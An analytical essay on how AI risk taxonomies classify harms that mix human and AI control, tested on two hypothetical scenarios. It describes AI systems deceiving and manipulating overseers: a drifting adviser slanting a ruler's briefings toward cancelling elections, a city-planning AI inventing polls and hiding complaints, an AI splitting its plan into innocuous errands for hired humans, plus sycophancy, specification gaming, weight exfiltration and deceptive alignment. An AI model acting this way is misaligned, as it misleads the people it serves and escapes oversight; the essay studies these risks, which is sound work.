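# How AI risk taxonomies classify outcomes that mix human and AI control

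## What the taxonomies sort, and two scenarios to test them

An AI risk taxonomy sorts the harms artificial intelligence might cause into classes. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gathered 74 such frameworks, all but five of them from after 2020, and drew 1,725 entries from them. Some frameworks group harms by the area of life they affect, with lost privacy in one class and lost jobs in another. Others group them by cause, which is usually a person or system at fault. A person may have used an AI system to do damage, or the system may have pursued aims that nobody gave it or made an error. Some frameworks also keep a class for harm with no culprit.

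Harm is easy to classify when a fraudster has a chatbot write his phishing letters, or when a warehouse robot misreads a label and drops a crate. It is harder to classify when human and AI decisions both matter and neither alone accounts for the result. Such mixed outcomes could arise when a ruler's AI adviser slowly acquires aims of its own, or when an AI system acts through people.

### What people want from a taxonomy

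A taxonomy can help find risks that people have overlooked. Safety engineers do this with fault trees. They start from the event they want to prevent and split the ways it could happen with a series of questions, making sure that the answers to each question cover every possibility. The end points then cover every possibility too, including some that nobody had worried about. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) applies this method to AI and argues that a taxonomy is worthwhile only to the extent that it reveals new risks or points to helpful interventions.

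Taxonomies can also help people choose those interventions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), groups risks by the kind of countermeasure they need. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches skilled people across most tasks.) Developers can use access rules and user monitoring against someone who tries to trick a model into helping with a cyberattack. If a model works against its own developer, thefix has to come from training and from security measures that treat the model as an untrusted insider. Slattery and colleagues likewise expect a full taxonomy to help companies and governments set priorities and decide where to place controls.

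Taxonomies also bear on responsibility. Critch and Russell based theirs on accountability: whose actions led to the risk, whether those people formed a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately. The label on an incident is likely to steer investigators toward the users if it is "misuse" and toward the developer if it is "misalignment", even though no taxonomy is a legal code.

These uses can conflict. Suppose a company releases a model with hardly any testing, and a criminal then uses it to forge documents. Someone choosing a safeguard may only need to know that the threat was a malicious user, but someone assigning blame will also want to consider the company's role. A scheme that allows only one class per case can't record both.

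### Exclusive classes, exhaustive classes and four basic terms

A scheme puts each case in exactly one class if its classes are exclusive, meaning no case falls into two of them, and exhaustive, meaning every case falls into at least one. Sorting people by year of birth meets both conditions, but sorting them by nationality meets neither, since some people have two nationalities and others have none. *An Improved Method for Taxonomy Development*, a paper on building classifications in information systems research, includes both properties in its definition of a taxonomy. Many AI risk taxonomies don't meet that definition. Slattery and colleagues observed that many put broad coverage ahead of exclusivity and let risks span several categories, while others stay compact and leave some risks out.

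Overlap between classes may be harmless when a developer is choosing safeguards, because the developer can apply the safeguards for both classes. But if the taxonomy is used to count incidents, some incidents will be counted twice. A taxonomy can put every harm in exactly one class and still be uninformative. Critch and Russell give the example of sorting harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number.

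The same word can also refer to risks that have little in common. Slattery and colleagues point out that "privacy" can refer to a model leaking its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. The basic terms for fault are just as ambiguous, so they need fixed meanings.

Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system. Misalignment is when an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. Accident is an older and broader term for harm from an AI system that behaves in ways nobody intended, whether the system is misaligned or just makes a mistake. Structural risk is harm that arises from incentives and interactions among many parties, with no single party at fault. Some frameworks call a similar class "systemic".

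These definitions rest on different questions. Misuse depends on what a person wanted, misalignment on what a system is aiming at, and structural risk on whether there is a culprit at all. All three questions can apply to a single event, so a case can meet two of the definitions. Whether a framework's classes are exclusive therefore depends on its sorting rule, the question or questions used to decide where a case belongs.

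### Where the usual split comes from

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in the short Lawfare essay *Thinking About Risks From AI*, described the division of AI risks into misuse and accidents as the prevailing approach and set out what they thought it missed. Misuse covered people using AI unethically, with malicious use as the clearest case. The category is therefore slightly broader than intentional harm. Accidents covered harm from systems behaving in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misunderstands its surroundings and crashes.

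They objected that both classes direct attention to the last step before the harm, to the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved, when the chain of causes is often much longer. Their example was the railways of 1914. On one reading of how the First World War began, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, but if that reading is right, they made the war more likely even though they ran as designed and nobody misused them.

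A case closer to AI came in 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving cars hit and killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would make this a textbook accident. Investigators later found that the car had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe allowed that better engineers might have helped, but argued that the career and market pressures would have remained.

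They proposed a structural perspective, based on a test that has proved useful in later frameworks. The test is to imagine that one party had behaved differently. If the harm would have been much less likely had a malicious user had other motives, or had an engineer been more careful, it makes sense to focus on that party. They argued that in many situations the risk would stay about the same. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

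They meant this perspective to complement the other two, although "structural" now often appears as a category alongside "misuse". The forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, which draws on Zwetsloot's talks, stresses the same point. It argues that any risk can have structural causes, so asking what share of AI risk is structural makes sense only after defining a category, and the edges of that category will be vague. The post allows that the Uber crash could also count as an accident. A commenter replied that it is not an accident when engineers choose looking good over safety. The dispute over the word continued under another post, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is existential risk).

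So the familiar three-way split began as two classes and a warning about them. Anyone who turns the warning into a third class has to decide how to classify a case like Uber's, where a machine failed to stop, particular people had disabled its brake, and their incentives encouraged them to do so.

### The ruler scenario

A head of government comes to rely on an AI adviser. At first it summarizes his briefings. Later it also recommends appointments and drafts his orders. Its developers update it many times over several years, and its aims gradually drift from those it had when he started using it, without anyone noticing. The briefings focus a little more on unrest, the candidates it recommends are less inclined to object, and the draft orders become bolder. Eventually he signs orders that postpone the elections. He has read the orders, agrees with them, and believes they are his own.

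The scenario can vary in two ways. The first is whether he meant to seize power before the drift began. If he did, the adviser supplied the occasion and the wording for something he already wanted. If not, he got the wish itself from his briefings. The second is whether an outside company or his own state built the adviser. Together these give four versions, and a framework may treat some of them differently.

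The starting point has real precedents. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, has published an answer from Google's chatbot Gemini to support his side of a political dispute, according to The Korea Times' *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (2026), though his office said he used it to check legal facts and not to make decisions. The company version resembles a case in Sweden, where the prime minister said he asked ChatGPT for a second opinion. In *When Politicians Mistake AI Hype for Strategy*, Tavares (2025) warned that European leaders who do this risk handing their decision-making to companies under American control. The state version resembles Albania's AI "minister" for public procurement, which came from the country's own information agency, according to WBUR's *The world has its first AI government official* (2025). Nobody has shown drifting aims in any of these cases.

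Goal drift, a gradual change in what an AI system in use pursues, has some experimental support. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) gave AI agents a goal in their standing instructions and then pressured them to abandon it. All the agents drifted to some degree, and they drifted further when they had first spent longer on an intermediate goal. A blunt reminder in the instructions that profit was the agent's "one and only goal" reduced the drift considerably. In a follow-up, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), newer agents running a simulated hedge fund mostly held to their goal under pressure. But when they continued from a record of work in which a weaker agent had already drifted, they often adopted the drift.

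The agents drifted within one simulated task, whereas the ruler's adviser changes over years and across updates. The follow-up comes closest to the scenario, since a new version of an adviser would presumably inherit its predecessor's notes and old drafts, and a sounder model might then continue in the direction the old one had taken. This extrapolates from a trading game, so it gives the drift in the scenario only weak support.

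It also matters who built the adviser. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how AI companies use their systems internally, describes how governments that depend on advanced AI for critical operations could gradually lose political power to the companies that control it, without anyone planning a seizure. If a company built the ruler's adviser, that company's influence grows as he relies on the adviser more. If his own state built it, the officials who should catch the drift answer to the ruler, who stays in office because of it.

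### The proxy scenario

An AI system has an aim that its developer did not intend. Some of the steps towards it require a body or a legal identity, such as collecting a parcel, opening an account in person or plugging a device into a machine behind a locked door. The AI cannot do these things, so it gets people to do them.

The state of mind of those people varies. They may be accomplices who have learned the AI's goal and either want it too or want a share of the proceeds. They may be deceived into thinking that they work for a courier firm. Or they may be paid and indifferent, suspecting that something is wrong but not wanting to find out.

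Criminal lawyers have distinguished all three sorts of helper for centuries, and Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, applies their distinctions to AI agents that hire people online. In his example, an agent breaks a terrorist plot into errands, such as hiring storage space and buying tickets to a sporting event. Each errand is legal, and a worker who sees only one has no reason to suspect the rest. English law calls such a worker an innocent agent. In an old case Krook describes, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she, not knowing it was poisoned, gave it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder but not his wife. Workers who deliberately avoid asking questions are at greater legal risk, because wilful ignorance may count as a guilty mind.

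Saunders's case was manageable because the act could be traced from the person who unknowingly carried it out to a guilty man. In Krook's terrorist plot, the act can also be traced to a man, the user who tricked the agent into planning the attack. In the proxy scenario, it is traced to the AI, which the law does not regard as capable of having a guilty mind. Krook considers a similar case in which an agent sets up a pyramid scheme after its user asks it for lots of money. He finds that neither the user nor the developer intended a crime, and that the hired workers are liable only if they knew about the scheme, so it is possible for nobody to be liable.

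The versions with deceived or indifferent people are also easy to arrange. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, studied an online marketplace where AI agents can hire people. They found that workers could not reliably tell whether a person or a machine was employing them, and that workers saw a description of the task but not its purpose.

### Why these cases are hard

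In a plain case of misuse, one person wants the harm, knows what is happening, carries out the act and benefits from it. The two scenarios divide these roles among several parties.

| Party | Wants the outcome | Knows what is going on | What it does | What it gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler | Perhaps, if he meant to seize power before the drift | Knows the orders, not what shaped them | Signs every order | Stays in office |
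| AI adviser | Its drifted aims favour it | Has the drafts and what it left out of them | Advises and drafts, cannot sign | Advances its aims |
| Company or state that built the adviser | No | Unaware of the drift | Trains and updates the adviser | Fees and influence, or a ruler who stays on |
| AI in the proxy scenario | Yes | Has the whole plan | Plans and instructs | Advances its aim |
| People it uses | Only the accomplices | Accomplices know, the deceived do not, the indifferent avoid knowing | Carry out the physical steps | Wages, or a share |
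| Developer of that AI | No | Unaware of the plan | Built and released the system | Nothing from the harm itself |

Sorting by intent uses one column of this table and sorting by who acted uses another, so the two rules may identify different parties. The column headings are also open to dispute when applied to an AI, because it is far from obvious what it takes for a system to want or know something. The frameworks differ in how much they assume about this.

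Asking whether a human or an AI was in control is too coarse a question for either scenario, on the account of control in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The ruler can still achieve goals, since his ministries obey him and the elections do not take place, but it has become doubtful whether he sets them. The paper adds that control comes in degrees, that one party can have it while another has lost it, and that people can lose it without any AI gaining it.

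Much of the literature nonetheless treats the two as alternatives. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents a dilemma: a misaligned AGI might take power from humanity, while a fully aligned one pursues human goals and so gives the people in charge of it more power than anyone can plausibly be trusted with. The ruler scenario has both a man with unchecked power and a misaligned system.

The two scenarios also differ in what would have prevented the harm. If the ruler had not already meant to stay in power, a sound adviser or a more sceptical ruler would probably have been enough for the elections to go ahead. If he had always meant to stay, he might have found a pretext without help. In the proxy scenario, a worker who refuses changes very little, because the AI can hire someone else the same afternoon, unless the step needs the person who holds a particular key.

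## Google DeepMind's four risk areas

Shah and colleagues group AI risks by the countermeasure they need. They wrote their 145-page paper of April 2025 as a plan for the AI company Google DeepMind, so it has to name safeguards the company can put in place. They concentrate on harm severe enough to hurt humanity as a whole, but they define their four risk areas broadly enough to cover harm from AI in general. The scheme seems unchanged since then. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, still recommended the paper as the best account of their team's overall vision. The Frontier Safety Framework, which Google DeepMind (2025) has revised more than once, is a separate document about capability thresholds.

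### Four areas, grouped by safeguard

| Area | What happens | Key driver | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user intentionally uses the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary | A hacker gets help with an attack on critical infrastructure |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent | The AI is an adversary | An AI gives confident answers that satisfy its overseers but that it knows are wrong |
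| Mistakes | A short series of outputs causes harm that the system did not know would follow | The real world is complex | An AI running a power grid overloads a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance |
| Structural risks | Harm arises from the way many people, organisations or AI systems interact, with no single one at fault | Incentives and culture | AI systems take over more and more political and economic responsibilities |

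Shah and colleagues sort risks this way because one kind of outcome can call for quite different safeguards. The first International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science, treats loss of control over AI as a single subject with three forms. Shah and colleagues divide it among three of their areas. They count deliberately setting an AI loose as misuse, because the measures that would prevent it resemble those against a terrorist who wants help with a weapon. If an AI escapes control without anyone wanting it to, they count it as misalignment. If people gradually hand over control and no AI seizes it, they count it as a structural risk.

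Samuel Albanie, one of the paper's authors, gave another example in episode 45 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025). A company worried about misuse can check a customer's past for evidence of his intentions, as banks do. A model has no outside history to check, so a company worried about misalignment needs other grounds for trusting it.

Shah and colleagues develop safeguards only for misuse and misalignment. They expect ordinary safety engineering to deal with most mistakes, for instance by testing a system in low-stakes settings first or running a separate check on its actions. They leave structural risks aside because each seems to need its own remedy, often a political one that no AI company could supply.

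In *On Google's Safety Plan*, the blogger thezvi called the scheme a "taxonomy of fault". In his paraphrase, the user has been bad, the AI has been bad on purpose, the AI has been bad by accident, or nobody is to blame. That description is fair, although the scheme was built around safeguards. Which safeguards work depends largely on who has bad intent, so the result looks like a scheme built around blame. The blogger also thought that fault is a poor guide to causes in unfamiliar situations, and mixed outcomes are a good test of that concern.

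### What an AI system "knows"

The line between misalignment and mistakes depends on what the AI knew, which is hard to establish for a machine. Shah and colleagues instead call an AI's behaviour misaligned if it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" that the system's designers would not endorse. A reason is intrinsic if the system could in principle predict it, which means it must be present in the system or in its training. It is enough that researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to detect the reason, even if the system cannot put it into words.

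Extrinsic reasons for harm come from the circumstances in which an AI acts. In Google DeepMind's example, an AI jokes about death to someone without knowing that they are at a funeral. The joke would normally be funny, but here it is hurtful because of a fact the AI had no access to, so Google DeepMind classes it as a mistake.

This makes "knowingly" much weaker than in ordinary speech. One of the paper's examples of misalignment is a system that rejects loan applications from minority groups too often, because some part of the model adjusts its evaluation to the applicant's group. Another is sycophancy. When researchers asked a model to assess arguments and told it whether the user liked them, its verdict matched the user's view 80% of the time. Neither system has to be plotting anything to count as misaligned. In a third example, an AI that trades shares has learned to commit fraud where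 it won't be caught, and it may "honestly believe" that its trades are legitimate. The fraud still counts as misalignment because the reason for it lies in the AI's training.

The other extreme is what Google DeepMind calls deceptive alignment, the risk that worries its researchers most. An AI pursues a long-term goal that it knows its developers do not share, and it deliberately takes power away from people to achieve it. The same risk area therefore includes both a subtle slant and a planned takeover.

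Grouping the biased loan decision with the takeover makes some sense because the remedy is similar. Overseers could catch both if they knew everything the AI "knew" when it produced an output and could judge that output correctly. But the test is so broad that the adviser in the ruler scenario would count as misaligned even without a secret plan, as long as it had a tendency that its designers would reject and that someone could, in principle, find inside it.

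### Two definitions of structural risk

The paper defines structural risk in two ways, which do not cover the same cases. The opening summary describes harm that arises from interactions between several parties and that nobody could have prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. This prevention test is close to the one Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed, which is to imagine that one party had acted differently.

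The later chapter on risk areas uses other conditions, classing a harm as a structural risk when no human or AI intends it and its cause extends over so long a period that there is, in principle, plenty of time to counteract it. The first condition separates structural risks from misuse and misalignment, and the second separates them from mistakes.

DeepMind's main political example passes both tests. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) call it gradual disempowerment. AI systems take over more and more of the work of running the economy and the state, until humanity has lost control without any single moment when an AI took it. Nobody intends this, and it takes years. One minister who refused to use AI, or one company that built a better model, would hardly change its course.

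Some of their other examples pass only the slow-harm test. They mention AI companions that distract people from real relationships, and AI that does so much of people's work that they lose their sense of achievement. These harms are slow and unintended, but a person could avoid them by changing his own habits. They also mention the risk that values become fixed because everyone relies on the same AI assistant for moral decisions. If everyone does use the same assistant, changing that one system might prevent much of this harm.

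The tests can also conflict the other way. Suppose several firms' trading programs set off one another's sales and crash a market within minutes. Each program works as designed, and replacing any one of them would not prevent the crash. This case passes the prevention test but fails the slow-harm test because nobody had time to react.

Shah and colleagues do not discuss the difference between the two definitions. It would hardly matter in their own work, since they set structural risks aside under either one. It matters more to anyone who uses the scheme to classify cases, especially when a harm is slow and unintended but somebody could have stopped it at one obvious point.

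### Mixtures of areas

Google DeepMind describes its four risk areas as "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive" and says that many real scenarios will be mixtures. For example, a misaligned AI might recruit a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Google DeepMind classes this as a combination of misuse and misalignment. For such cases, it recommends starting with the safeguards for each area involved, and it leaves safeguards designed for particular combinations to future work.

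The overlap may go further than this example suggests. In the interview with Albanie, Filan pointed out that if misuse means a user getting an AI to do something bad, and misalignment means an AI knowingly doing something bad, then the same act can be both, and Albanie agreed. The full definitions don't remove the overlap. If a model helps a hacker when it has everything it needs to recognise the attack, the hacker acts against the developer's intent, and the model knowingly does so too under the paper's broad notion of knowledge. Much ordinary misuse of a capable model could then also count as misalignment, although this is an inference from the definitions and the paper plainly treats such a case primarily as misuse.

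The overlap matters little to a developer, which must both train the model to refuse and monitor the hacker, whichever label the case gets. Someone counting incidents would need another rule, because the scheme does not specify which label comes first.

### The proxy scenario

The AI in the proxy scenario is misaligned, whoever helps it. What remains to be settled is whether its helpers add misuse.

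If the accomplice knows what he is doing, DeepMind's own example applies and the case combines both areas. The misuse label fits a little awkwardly, because DeepMind defines misuse as a user using an AI to cause harm, and here the AI is using the accomplice. The label fits better if he gets something from the AI in return, such as a copy of the stolen weights that he can use himself. An accomplice who drives the van for a share of the money and never touches the system is not obviously a user.

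If an AI system deceives a person into helping it, the case is not misuse, because the person intends no harm. In the paper's closest example, an AI system helping to plan a city designs a layout in which every neighbourhood is the same, which it considers the best design. It knows that most people would dislike the plan but believes they would agree "if they knew better". It cannot adopt the plan itself, so it persuades the city's planners to do so, invents polls that show public support, and hides the complaints it receives. Shah and colleagues class this as misalignment and do not mention misuse, although human officials adopted the plan.

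They also suggest how such a system might come about. Its training may sometimes have rewarded it for changing people's minds, and it may have learned to distrust human oversight and get around it. Both explanations concern the AI rather than what the planners should have noticed, which makes sense if the purpose is to find safeguards for the developer.

The indifferent helper is harder to classify. Krook explained that criminal law may treat his wilful ignorance as a guilty mind, but Shah and colleagues give no rule for it. Their definition of misuse requires that a user intentionally cause harm, so his case seems to fit best under misalignment alone.

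The label depends on the helper's state of mind, even if the AI sends all three people the same instructions. In each version, the developer would first want to limit what the AI can buy or whom it can pay, keep records of what it does, and have another system check its plans. Misuse safeguards add something only if the helper is also a customer. They would not affect a courier who has never opened an account with the company and has nothing suspicious in his past. Learning who was really employing him would help, but telling him is up to the marketplace that hired him. This may be the sort of safeguard that the authors leave to future work on combinations.

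The AI could also turn to other AI systems for help. Filan recalled a case from the paper in which a misaligned AI misuses another AI by asking it for information that helps it do harm. He asked what a dangerous request would look like when it comes from an AI, and Albanie said they had left that question out of the paper. Albanie added that their approach does not explicitly handle harm that builds up piecemeal across many parties, perhaps involving models from different developers. This omission is important for the proxy scenario because the AI would hide its plan from its helpers by splitting it into harmless-looking errands.

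### The ruler scenario

Shah and colleagues do not discuss a head of government whose adviser drifts. All four placements below are inferences from their definitions.

| | A company built the adviser | His own state built the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| He had no plan to stay in power before the drift | Misalignment, and possibly a structural risk as well | Misalignment at first, doubtful once he wants to stay |
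| He already planned to stay in power | Misuse and misalignment | Misuse does not apply, misalignment is doubtful |

The case is easiest to classify if a company built the adviser and the ruler had not considered staying in office. It is not misuse, because the ruler, who is the user, did not set out to cause harm. He believes that the unrest in his briefings is real and that a postponement is justified. It is also not a mistake under the paper's definition, because the harm came from years of advice rather than a short series of outputs.

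Misalignment fits the adviser case well, because the slant towards unrest and bolder orders is in the system or its training, and the company would not endorse it. The city-planning example supports this placement, since officials there also approve a plan that an AI has shaped. The city AI deceives the planners deliberately, but the paper's notion of knowledge does not require deliberate deception.

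Whether the case is also a structural risk depends on the definition. It fails the prevention test, because a change in either the adviser or the ruler would probably have saved the elections. The slow-harm test is less clear. People had years to correct the drift, and neither the company nor the ruler intended the outcome, so the result depends on whether the adviser did. If the adviser has developed something that deserves to be called an intention, the case fails this test too. If it has only acquired a tendency, like the biased loan system, no human or AI intends the harm and the case passes. It is then both misaligned and structural, because the definition of misalignment uses a broad notion of knowing, while the definition of structural risk leaves "intends" undefined.

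The two definitions differ most clearly in a case without drift, where the adviser keeps its original aims and gives good advice, but the ruler defers to it a little more each year until he no longer governs in any real sense. thezvi thought the scheme missed this kind of case. He described a person who keeps deferring to an AI and gradually loses control of his own decisions, without any misuse, misalignment or mistake by the AI, and called this the one-person version of gradual disempowerment. He accepted "structural" as the right label when a whole society does this but felt that it missed the individual. The slow-harm test does cover the individual, and the paper's examples of companions and lost achievement suggest that this was intended. The prevention test excludes the ruler's case because he could have stopped deferring.

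The paper's mistakes category covers only mistakes made by an AI. He also suggested widening it to include human mistakes, where the AI does what the person intended and the person was wrong. The category would then cover a ruler who misreads an honest briefing and signs a disastrous order.

Suppose instead that the ruler had planned to stay in power all along. If he uses the company's adviser to prepare the orders, he is a user causing harm against the developer's intent, which is misuse. The adviser is still misaligned, because its advice has shifted for reasons its developer would reject. The authors' recommendation to combine safeguards applies here, though it might achieve less than usual, because the ruler could keep his plan even if the company repaired the adviser, and could still use his ministries if it cut off his access.

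#### Goal drift as future work

The adviser's drift is partly outside the paper's scope, because Shah and colleagues list goal drift among the risks they defer until more evidence is available. The drift they have in mind could happen if a powerful model reasoned for so long during use that it revised its basic concepts of the world, which might change the meaning of goals framed in the old concepts. It could also happen if the model learned so much from what it read during a task that its behaviour no longer matched what its training instilled. They judged current models far too weak at this kind of learning for it to be an immediate concern, though they expect that many of their techniques could be extended to address it.

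thezvi suspected that they were already wrong about the timing. One piece of their evidence has certainly aged. They cited ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI, as a test of the skill that models lacked. The ARC Prize Foundation (July 2026), in *Claude Opus 5*, gave that model a score of 97.5% on the first version of the test. Solving short puzzles does not show that a model's goals will change over months of use, but the puzzles can no longer serve as evidence that the necessary learning ability is far away.

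The ruler's adviser could also drift because its developers update it repeatedly, and training could go wrong each time. The paper covers this kind of drift under misalignment and describes two causes. In specification gaming, the training may reward the wrong thing, as when officials give higher marks to more dramatic briefings. In goal misgeneralisation, the system may learn a goal that fits its training but leads it astray in new situations. The paper's plan does not cover drift that comes from the adviser's own reasoning between updates, though the ruler probably couldn't tell the two kinds of drift apart.

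### Whose intent counts

The definitions of misuse and misalignment both depend on the developer's intent. This makes sense in an AI company's plan, since the developer installs the safeguards against its users or its own model, but it assumes that the developer wants to prevent the harm.

That assumption can fail when the state builds the adviser. Suppose, again without drift, that the ruler tells his information agency to build a model that will help him cancel the elections. The agency does so willingly, and the model works as intended. This case falls outside all four areas, even though the ruler is clearly to blame. It is neither misuse nor misalignment, because neither the ruler nor the model acts against the developer's intent. It is not a mistake, because everyone knew what would follow. It is not a structural risk either, because the ruler intended the harm and a change in his behaviour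 would have prevented it.

Google DeepMind's definitions of the four risk areas do not settle where a ruler who owns the AI developer belongs, and the paper says that the areas are not exhaustive. Its discussion of misuse warns that AI may concentrate power in the hands of those who control it, because a bad actor who can automate his work depends less on other people. Its list of structural risks includes AI surveillance and the possibility that dictatorships become more stable.

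Drift also makes the adviser harder to classify. On the short definition, a misaligned system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. If the ruler always wanted the elections gone, and his agency wants what he wants, then the drifted adviser is not misaligned, because its developer welcomes the result. It could still be misaligned on the longer definition, which concerns reasons that the designers would not endorse. The agency might be glad of the postponement but alarmed to learn that its adviser had been selecting the news to bring it about. If the agency did not mind, the adviser would count as aligned.

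If the ruler had no such plan at the start, the developer's intent may change along the way. At first the agency wants an honest adviser, and the slanted briefings go against that wish. Over time the briefings persuade the ruler that he must stay, and he passes the new wish on to the agency. The adviser now does what its developer intends because it helped change that intent. Shah and colleagues do not say when to measure intent. Measuring it when the adviser was built would keep the case classified as misalignment, but it would also make every later change of policy look like a departure from the developer's wishes.

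The same problem weakens Google DeepMind's claim that misalignment is a property of the AI system, so that examining the model is enough to assess it for particular inputs, while the other three areas require looking at how people are using the system. Examining the adviser could reveal that it favours postponing elections, but not whether the developer objects. Of two identical copies, one might count as misaligned because the company that developed it objects, and the other as aligned because its developer is a ruler who wants the postponement.

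One remedy would be to count the intent of the engineers who trained the adviser instead of that of the man they answer to. This works if they privately oppose him, but not if they share his aims or have never thought about the elections. Another would be to leave the developer out of the definitions. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), the blog post that introduced the paper, does this, perhaps only for simplicity. It describes misuse as a human deliberately using an AI system for harmful purposes, which covers the ruler no matter who built his adviser. It describes misalignment as an AI pursuing a goal that differs from human intentions. That wording doesn't specify which humans, and in this scenario the ruler may intend to stay in office while the voters intend to choose someone else.

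## Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside's four sources of catastrophe

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts risks by type of cause. Under this scheme, a government can use AI maliciously whether it bought the system or built it. By contrast, Google DeepMind's definitions of misuse and misalignment depend on what the developer wants, so a ruler who owns the developer of his AI adviser can fall outside all four of DeepMind's risk areas.

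Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, of the Center for AI Safety, wrote for a general audience and illustrated each kind of risk with invented stories. They cover only catastrophes, meaning events that devastate vast numbers of people, and they count a permanent dystopia among the worst. A single postponed election is too small to qualify, so the ruler scenario belongs in their taxonomy only if it leads to a regime that nobody can remove.

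### Sorting by proximate cause

| Source | Kind of cause | What happens | Some proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | People use AI on purpose to cause widespread harm | Restricted access, customer checks, liability for developers |
| AI race | Environmental or structural | Competition pushes states and companies to deploy unsafe AI or hand control to it | Safety regulation, international agreements, public control of general-purpose AI |
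| Organizational risks | Accidental | Complex systems and weak safety practices lead to accidents | Outside testers, internal audits, a chief risk officer |
| Rogue AIs | Internal | AI systems pursue goals against human interests | Keeping AI out of the riskiest uses, research on honesty, an international off-switch |

Hendrycks and colleagues call these four kinds of cause "proximate" but do not define the word. Lawyers use it for a cause close enough to a harm for a court to hold someone responsible. In ordinary use it means the cause nearest to the harm. One of the paper's examples is the Ford Pinto. The car's fuel tank sat near the rear bumper and could explode in a collision, so its position was a proximate cause of the resulting deaths. A more remote cause was competition from imported cars, which had led Ford to plan to design and build the Pinto in only 25 months.

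The rule of picking the nearest cause should place each case under a single source. Most AI companies compete and most make mistakes, so if remote causes counted, nearly every case would fall under several sources.

But Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Pinto as a warning about competition, its remote cause. Their invented stories are also inconsistent about whether the nearest or a remote cause decides the category. In one, a startup releases a biology model to approved researchers, the model leaks, and extremists use it to design a virus. In another, a company overrides its chief risk officer's warnings about hacking, and terrorists use its next model to steal nuclear and biological secrets. In both, a company lets a dangerous model out and a violent group acts last, yet the first story illustrates malicious use and the second organizational risks. In a third story, automated armies go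 to war after one system wrongly detects an attack. The story illustrates the AI race, although the nearest cause of the war is a malfunction.

The label seems to depend on which cause the chapter is about. That is fine for an introduction, but it gives little guidance on how to classify a new case. Competition harms nobody until a person deploys something or a system fails, so it is almost never the nearest cause. Classifying strictly by nearest cause would therefore leave the AI race category almost empty, even though it worries Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside most. They think a failure to stop AI races would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe.

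Hendrycks and colleagues cite Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) for their four kinds of cause. Slattery and colleagues also used its scheme as a starting point. Yampolskiy classifies how an AI system became dangerous (on purpose, by mistake, through its environment or independently) and whether this happened before or after its release. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted these categories to classify how a harm came about, and the meanings changed. Yampolskiy's "environment" covers unusual events such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in the computer's memory, not competition. He treats goals that developers got wrong as mistakes, while Hendrycks and colleagues treat them as an internal cause.

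Yampolskiy admits that most of the problems he lists fit several categories, and that he put each in the one where it was most likely to occur. Hendrycks and colleagues did not adopt this rule or offer another.

### Power, persuasion and delegation

Hendrycks and colleagues classify the concentration of power as malicious use, calling it "top-down" misuse. They imagine governments responding to AI-assisted terrorism with mass surveillance and by restricting AI to a few trusted groups. These measures could lead to a totalitarian regime. The regime would need fewer officials to cooperate, and it might outlast its dictator because his AI systems would keep operating after his death.

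In this argument, people hold the power and use AI to exercise it. Their intent is less clear, since the trusted few may have begun by trying to prevent an attack. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* makes the same point about AI censorship, which might start as honest fact-checking. The paper's class for intentional harm therefore includes regimes that nobody set out to build.

Persuasion appears under two of the sources, malicious use and rogue AIs. Powerful people might exploit the trust that users place in chatbots, or a rogue AI might manipulate people for its own ends. The same slanted briefing could fall under either source, depending on whether a person or the AI was behind the slant.

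The argument about delegation begins with war. AI speeds up combat, so commanders need more AI to keep up. Eventually they can no longer judge the situation themselves and have to hand over decisions. Each side might prefer less automation but does not trust the other to hold back. A leader might accept a 10% chance of losing control of weaponised AI if the alternative seemed to be a 99% chance of losing the war.

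In civilian life, the handover would look like gradual disempowerment, which Google DeepMind counts as a structural risk. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss it under the AI race, although they expect people to give up tasks "out of convenience", a motive distinct from competition.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside also argue from natural selection. Developers copy the systems that succeed, and customers favour useful and pleasant ones, so traits that increase an AI's influence can spread even if the AI has no malice. The ruler's adviser could drift in this way. If the ruler keeps the versions whose advice he enjoys and complains about the others, his choices may move the adviser further towards what he likes to hear with each update.

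### How an AI goes rogue

Proxy gaming is one of four mechanisms that come under rogue AIs. It is much the same as what Google DeepMind calls specification gaming. For example, an AI playing a boat-racing game found it could score more by circling three targets, crashing and catching fire, than by finishing the race.

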